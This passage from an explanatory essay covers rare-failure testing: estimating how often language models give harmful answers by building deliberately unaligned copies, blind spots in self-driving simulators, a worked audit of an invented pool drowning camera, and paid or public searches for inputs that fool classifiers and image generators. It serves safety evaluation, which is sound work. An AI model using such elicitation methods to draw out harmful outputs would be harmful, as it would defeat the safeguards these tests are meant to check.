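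Angell and colleagues found harmful answers faster by making an unsafe version of each model, altering its internal activity as it wrote. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. However, rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will behave in use.

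*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to probabilities as low as one in a billion by training a copy of the model to produce the rare output often. For events with known probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller of the two models tested, 95% of repeated estimates for each of these events fell, on average, within a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) of the true probability. The events were also simple, such as a particular token appearing, and both models were tiny by current standards.

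Yang and colleagues also identify the main way such an estimate fails, which they call *under-coverage*. Training may make the copy very likely to produce a few easily found versions of the failure but unlikely to produce the others. Most estimates will then be too low, and an occasional one will be far too high because it contains a single example with an enormous weight.

### When the simulator has the same blind spot

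Under-coverage is a fault in q, the mix of situations in the test. A mistake in p, the description of real use, is worse because no choice of q can correct it.

Feng and colleagues' simulated traffic contains only vehicles, so p is zero for a person crossing between intersections, as the woman in Tempe was. The simulator will never generate that crossing by itself, and if a tester adds one by hand, its weight is zero divided by q, which is zero. The car could hit every such pedestrian without changing the estimated crash rate, so a zero prior is dangerous in a test as well as in a car's suppression rule.

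This fault is especially likely when the same company builds the car and the simulator. Engineers who believe that nobody crosses a certain kind of road may leave such crossings out of both the car's design and the simulation, and the car will then pass its simulated tests.

A probability that is merely too low also distorts the result. In the example with 10,000 drives, suppose the simulator has a car cut in and brake on one drive in 100,000, when the real frequency is one in 10,000. The true failure rate is then 22 per million instead of the estimated 4. The standard error of 7% doesn't include this error, because it measures only random sampling variation within the simulator. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines risk as the probability of a dangerous event "under standard traffic conditions", so its results depend on what the modellers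 consider standard.

The track tests may also have left the car's perception untested. The virtual cars apparently reached the software as ready-made positions and speeds, so the car's cameras and other sensors did not have to detect them. Such a test can measure how well a car responds to a sudden cut-in, but not whether it recognises an obstacle too late or keeps reclassifying it. Feng and colleagues do limit their claim to the car's "behavioral competency".

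Language-model tests have the same weakness. Jones and colleagues drew their test questions and their later questions from the same source and did not examine what happens if users start asking different things. Attackers will, because they change their questions when the old ones stop working. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything a user might type. This could reveal that a catastrophic output is possible, but the estimated probability would apply to that artificial distribution, not to real use.

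### What real records can add

Testers can use crash records to find situations that a simulator lacks. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Fully automated driving was generally safer than human driving in similar conditions, but it did worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Testers could therefore simulate more turns at dusk.

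But crash records help much more with q than with p. They show that people get hit while crossing between intersections, so the test should include such crossings. To calculate the weight, testers also need to know how often people cross there safely, but people don't report safe crossings.

Field recordings can supply some of the missing frequencies. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the University of Michigan's simulations use data from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, which record the speed and direction of everything from cars to pedestrians. This improves on a model that includes only vehicles, though sensors at an intersection will probably record few people who cross halfway down the block.

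A theory of behaviour can substitute for missing recordings. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, note that driving data often contain only typical behaviour. They model road users as making decisions with limited information and attention, so the model can produce mistakes that nobody recorded. But the estimated frequency of such a mistake depends entirely on the theory, and there may be no data to check it against.

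Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from chatbot companies' records of past conversations or from a small trial release. This is a good way to estimate risks from familiar uses, but it helps less with a more capable model, because people will ask it to do things they never asked of the old one.

Recordings could also put an upper bound on the risk that a driving simulator leaves out. Suppose engineers search n miles of recorded traffic for encounters that the simulator cannot produce, and find none. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that such encounters happen at most about 3/n times per mile. Even if every such encounter killed someone, together they would add at most about 3/n deaths per mile.

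To keep that addition below the human death rate, the engineers would need 275 million miles of recordings, the same distance as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But these miles are much easier to collect. Human drivers can record them, because the check is about the traffic, not the car's response to it, and a software update does not make them obsolete. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so recording about one mile in 11,000 for a year would be enough, provided the sample was representative.

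Recognising the encounters that the simulator lacks is still an unsolved problem. Driving 275 million miles at 25 mph would produce 11 million hours of video, far too much for people to watch, so software would have to sort it. Software that can't recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a road may file the recording under something the simulator already includes.

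## Auditing a filter before deployment

Many blind spots come from settings an engineer chose, which makes them easier to find than dangers missing from a simulator. An auditor can list those settings, work out the worst event each one could make the system miss, and stage that event as a test.

### A pool camera that ignores still shapes

Suppose a company makes a camera system to help lifeguards in public pools. The software tracks underwater shapes and sounds an alarm when it detects a swimmer who has been under for 10 seconds. In early trials it misidentified drains and shadows as swimmers and produced 41 false alarms a day. An engineer added a suppression rule that treats any shape that stays still for 5 seconds as part of the pool. False alarms fell to one a day, but the rule can also suppress the alarm for an unconscious swimmer who is lying still.

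The company and its numbers are invented, and real products should not have this flaw. The International Organization for Standardization's standard for these cameras, *Public swimming pools* (2017), requires an alarm within 15 seconds of a solid mass coming to rest on the pool floor. It also requires a camera to detect at least 80% of test cases and average no more than five false alarms a day per pool.

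The auditor starts by listing every setting that can stop the system from reacting.

| Setting | Reason | Owner | Deadliest input it could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore shapes that stay still for 5 seconds | Drains and shadows | Vision team | A swimmer who faints and sinks |
| Wait 10 seconds before the alarm | People swim under water | Product manager | A swimmer who goes still during the wait |
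| Ignore shapes below a minimum size | Toys and goggles | Vision team | A toddler seen from above |
| Recognise only swimmers, floats and fittings | No other labels in the training images | Data team | Two people tangled together |
| Act only at 80% confidence | Glare | Unknown | A swimmer in a dim corner |
| Let staff switch off part of the pool | Lessons and rescue drills | Pool manager | A swimmer in an area that nobody switched back on |

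An auditor can see the fault in the first two rows before running any test. The software dismisses a still shape after 5 seconds but waits 10 seconds before it sounds the alarm, so a swimmer has to keep moving under water for more than 5 seconds to set it off. Each setting looks reasonable by itself, and different people are responsible for them, so perhaps nobody has compared the two.

ISO's standard requires the last setting, with sensible limits. Staff must choose how long detection stays off in the area, the screen must show that it is off the whole time, and detection must resume automatically. The stopgap at Guam had no expiry date and was still in force two and a half years later.

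### Testing across each cut-off

To confirm the fault, testers change one condition in small steps from well below the cut-off to well above it. In this test, a diver sinks, moves for a set time and then lies still, repeating this 20 times for each length of time. The camera raises no alarms when the diver moves for 4 seconds or less, 9 at 5 seconds, 18 at 6 seconds and 19 at 8 seconds or more.

By the rule of three, 20 misses out of 20 are already strong evidence that recall for swimmers who go still at once is at most about 15%. The test takes an afternoon because the testers stage emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. If they had used only actors who struggled, they would have measured 95% recall and approved the camera.

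A sweep can also find a cut-off that the auditor doesn't know about. An auditor who had never seen Ford's software would have found its rule by driving toward a dummy car at every speed from 55 to 75 mph.

Testers should repeat the sweep under different conditions, because a limit that is safe in one may be wrong in another. *When and How Severely* (2026) measured how much sensor noise an AI driving model could tolerate in six kinds of scenario. A single limit based on the average was stricter than necessary in four of them.

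### Harmless lookalikes

A camera could pass these tests by sounding an alarm for anything that lies still. Auditors therefore pair each hazard with a harmless lookalike in the same place and light, such as a dummy on the pool floor and a shadow of the same size. The camera passes a pair only if it sounds an alarm for the dummy and not for the shadow. Without its stillness rule, it might sound an alarm for 18 of 20 dummies but also for 16 of 20 shadows, so it could pass at most four pairs.

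ISO's standard has a test of this kind. A swimmer stands still for 35 to 40 seconds at five places in shallow water, and the camera should not react.

Well-chosen pairs also show which feature a detector relies on. For the X-ray classifier that had learned to detect chest drains, a good pair would have been an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung and one of a lung that had re-expanded with the drain still in place.

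### Running without the rule in the background

To measure how many false alarms the stillness rule prevents, which tests with dummies can't show, the company runs a second copy of the software without the rule during normal opening hours. This copy records the alarms it would have raised but doesn't sound them.

Suppose a pool's drowning detection system records 1,200 extra reports in 30 days, or 40 a day. Staff check the images and find 900 drains and other fittings, 255 shadows and reflections, 42 dropped objects and 3 people holding their breath on the bottom. Somebody has to watch the reports as they arrive, because one could be a real drowning.

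In the log, most of the rule's benefit comes from ignoring fittings that never move. The company can replace the rule with a narrower one that ignores a shape only if the shape also appears in a picture of the empty pool taken that morning. That leaves 300 reports. A second camera at a different angle can distinguish a flat shadow from a body. If it rejects four-fifths of the shadows, 96 reports remain, or 3.2 a day. With the one false alarm a day that the system already produces, the total is 4.2, which is within ISO's limit.

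Ford could have used the same method in customers' cars by logging each time the cruise control would have braked if its rule hadn't prevented it, and whether the driver braked. Those logs would have produced the estimate of false braking that Ford has never published.

### Recall by slice

Testers then measure recall separately for each kind of drowning that the list of settings brought up. The shares in this table are guesses.

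| Kind of drowning | Share of drownings | Recall now | Recall after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer moves for more than 5 seconds | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Swimmer goes still sooner, main area | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Swimmer goes still sooner, corner or slope | 15% | 0% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 48% | 90% |

If the company's own trial had used nine struggling actors for every still dummy, it would have measured a recall of about 86%. Accuracy would be even more misleading. If the camera tracks 100,000 shapes a month, the current version is about 99.97% accurate, while the better one, which raises more false alarms, is about 99.87% accurate.

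The low figure for corners and slopes is realistic. ukactive's *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021), by a British trade body for gyms and leisure centres, tested systems at four pools and found lower detection rates in both places. ISO's test does not include corners. Performance also fell when at least ten people were swimming, especially when the test used a smaller, more lifelike dummy.

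Testers also have to decide what counts as a catch. In ukactive's version of the standard test, the systems raised the alarm within two seconds of the set time in only 46% of cases, though they raised it within 30 seconds in 84%. Many of the failures were early alarms, and counting those up to five seconds early would have raised the 46% to 73%. An early alarm helps the person drowning, but a system that reacts sooner may also produce more false alarms.

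ISO's *Public swimming pools* (2026), a draft standard for systems that recognise a drowning before the person reaches the bottom, includes a form of recall by slice. A system must detect 80% of all test cases and at least 60% for each of three behaviours: sinking with a struggle, sinking without one and floating face down. The invented camera would fail on sinking without a struggle. The draft recommends dividing the tests equally among the behaviours but requires only one test of each. A single test can only score 0% or 100%, so it is weak evidence of whether recall is above 60%.

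### Alarm fatigue and the final choice

One objection to removing a filter is that lifeguards will stop responding to alarms, and ukactive's research supports it. Lifeguards who used the systems said that false alarms distracted them and made them trust the system less, and pool operators named false alarms and cost as the two main barriers to buying one.

The audit should therefore compare how many swimmers lifeguards would help. The response rates below are invented, and a real audit would measure them with unannounced drills.

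| Version | False alarms a day | Recall | Real alarms that lifeguards act on | Drowning swimmers helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 1 | 48% | 98% | 47% |
| No rule | 41 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Picture of empty pool and second camera | 4.2 | 90% | 95% | 85% |

Simply deleting the rule would make the pool more dangerous. It would help only if lifeguards still acted on more than about 52% of real alarms. The engineer who added the rule was right about false alarms but chose a filter that was much too broad.

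The weighted cost supports the third version. Suppose lifeguards at this pool fail to notice a drowning swimmer once in 50 years. Compared with the current rule, the third version adds 1,168 false alarms a year and helps one more swimmer every 130 years, or about 150,000 false alarms for each extra swimmer helped. If a lifeguard takes 10 seconds to check each alarm, that is about 420 hours of work to give one person a chance of survival. The company should make the change before it sells the system.

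### Paying people to find confident errors

A trained model often has no written rules for an auditor to list. Its most dangerous errors may be ones it makes with high confidence, which researchers call *unknown unknowns*. Reviewers rarely see these errors because they tend to check the cases the model is unsure about.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find pages that two classifiers had missed. The classifiers were meant to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so if a classifier catches 95% of such pages, someone reading random pages would have to read about 20,000 to find one miss.

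The team's first design paid workers a cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. Workers had to wait minutes or hours for a person to check their submissions, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the team began showing the classifier's answer immediately, workers started submitting harmless pages that it had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some also submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

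The final design had separate tasks for misses and false alarms. The reward grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents for a completely confident error.

Attenberg and colleagues compared this with a stratified sample, spread evenly across the classifier's confidence scores.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
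| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | 25% |

In a quarter of the errors workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. A model trained on some of these errors could recognise others, which shows that they had something in common. That model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods had found different weaknesses.

The comparison is in pages, not hours, and finding a page that fools a classifier may take longer than checking one from a list. The method also can't be used to estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because that still requires a weighted sample.

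### Later searches for unknown unknowns

In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) gave people a more specific task. Their software first approximated a classifier's behaviour with short rules, such as "a film review that contains 'best' and not 'bad' is positive". Workers then edited a review so that it still fitted the rule but had the opposite meaning. Measured by errors found minus the cost of finding them, this method did 32% to 69% better than an automatic search on three sets of text. Vandenhof and Law created the classifier's blind spots by removing some of the training data, so natural ones may be harder to find.

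An auditor can also test a written rule by looking for dangerous cases it would dismiss. For example, anyone who knows pools could point out that the rule "a still shape is harmless" would miss an unconscious swimmer.

Other projects have given the search to the public or to language-model agents. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was a public competition to find innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures, with a leaderboard as an incentive. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (2024), language-model agents generalised from a classifier's known confident errors to write new examples for retraining. The retrained classifier made fewer confident errors, but this is only indirect evidence that retraining had removed the blind spots.

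In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) had language models design obstacle courses for a simulated robot. They ran 512 of these courses 50 times each and compared them with two sets of 512 random courses. The robot failed and collided more often on the language models' courses, the worst of which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start. But the models usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and targets, so part of the difference may come from crowding rather than clever placement. A random generator set to the same maximum would have been a fairer comparison. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods, because the random courses covered the room more evenly.

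### ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles* (2022), is the main standard for hazards that arise when driver assistance and self-driving systems work as designed. It covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a poor specification or limited performance. Ford's cruise-control rule and Uber's one-second hold are examples of such hazards, because they could cause harm without any part breaking.

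The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Developers have to fix or limit the known unsafe scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to search for unknown unsafe scenarios, for instance with simulations and long road tests. The fainting swimmer starts as an unknown unsafe scenario, becomes known when the auditor fills in the table, and becomes safe if the new camera works.

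*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the steps. Developers specify the system, identify hazards and set a limit for the remaining risk. They then look for weaknesses and for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. They modify the system if necessary, test it on known and unknown scenarios, decide whether to release it and then monitor it in use.

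An annex to the standard gives an example of this for automatic emergency braking. The system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If a country's vehicles cover 600 billion miles a year and have 400,000 such collisions, the limit is one false braking per 1.5 million miles. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 4.5 million miles without any false braking to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the limit.

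This example covers only false alarms, so a manufacturer that copied only this calculation would have a limit for phantom braking but none for failing to brake for a stopped car. In Betschinske and colleagues' model of the standard, developers must repeat the calculation for every kind of hazardous behaviour they identify.

The 2022 edition is still current. A second edition entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to the project page for ISO's *Road vehicles*.

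### UL 4600 and disclosure

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would apply to Waymo's cars but not to BlueCruise. The latest edition, the third, added self-driving trucks. The standard requires a *safety case*, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

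UL 4600 mainly adds to ISO 21448 a way to challenge the developer's reasoning. The pool camera's developer would have to claim in a safety case that ignoring still shapes is safe, and a reviewer could ask for the evidence. UL 4600 also has long lists of things to consider, but UL says that the lists are not exhaustive and that the standard's requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient".

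Neither standard guarantees that the public will learn about a filter. The introduction to ISO 21448 says that users need a proper understanding of a system's limitations, but this general statement does not require a manufacturer to publish a cut-off speed. Two recent proposals go somewhat further. ISO's December 2025 draft pool standard would require producers to identify and describe their systems' limits, and Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot operators to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis.

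### Choosing a remedy

ISO 21448's remedies include modifying the system, restricting its use and handing control to a person. For the pool camera, the realistic choices are a graded response, a second sensor, narrower operating conditions and a warning to lifeguards.

With a graded response, the camera could vibrate the nearest lifeguard's wristband after 10 seconds and sound a siren at 15, the latest ISO's standard allows. This is cheap and makes most false alarms less disruptive. But it works only if the software keeps the evidence, so the company would still have to remove the stillness rule. Lifeguards might also learn to ignore a wristband that vibrated 41 times a day.

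A second sensor is the best remedy here because it provides new evidence and can reduce both misses and false alarms. It has to fail for different reasons from the first, unlike flight 447's airspeed probes, which ice could block at the same time. Two cameras on the same wall may face the same glare, so one should be under water or on the opposite side.

The company could also sell the system only for indoor pools without windows, where there are fewer shadows. This restriction is easy to test but excludes many customers, and it protects people only if someone enforces it.

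The company should tell lifeguards about the blind spot whatever else it changes, because doing so takes almost no effort. But a warning is a poor substitute for a repair, because lifeguards would have to watch most closely for the swimmers they are most likely to overlook, which is the job they wanted the camera to help with.

### Can an audit find what nobody imagined?

Auditors may test only the dangers they think of. Starting from the settings reduces this problem, because "what could lie still in a pool?" is much easier to answer than "what could go wrong?". Using the background log takes even less imagination, since it records whatever the rule hides, including things nobody expected. It also helps if someone other than the rule's author describes the deadliest input.

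These methods work less well on a learned filter. No list of settings would have included chest drains, so auditors of trained models also need slice discovery and people who are paid to find errors.

An audit of the filters will also miss dangers that the system was never designed to detect. ISO's 2017 standard acknowledges that the cameras it covers can't detect every drowning, such as when a person is floating on or just below the surface. A camera could therefore miss someone floating face down even after an auditor had corrected every setting in the table.
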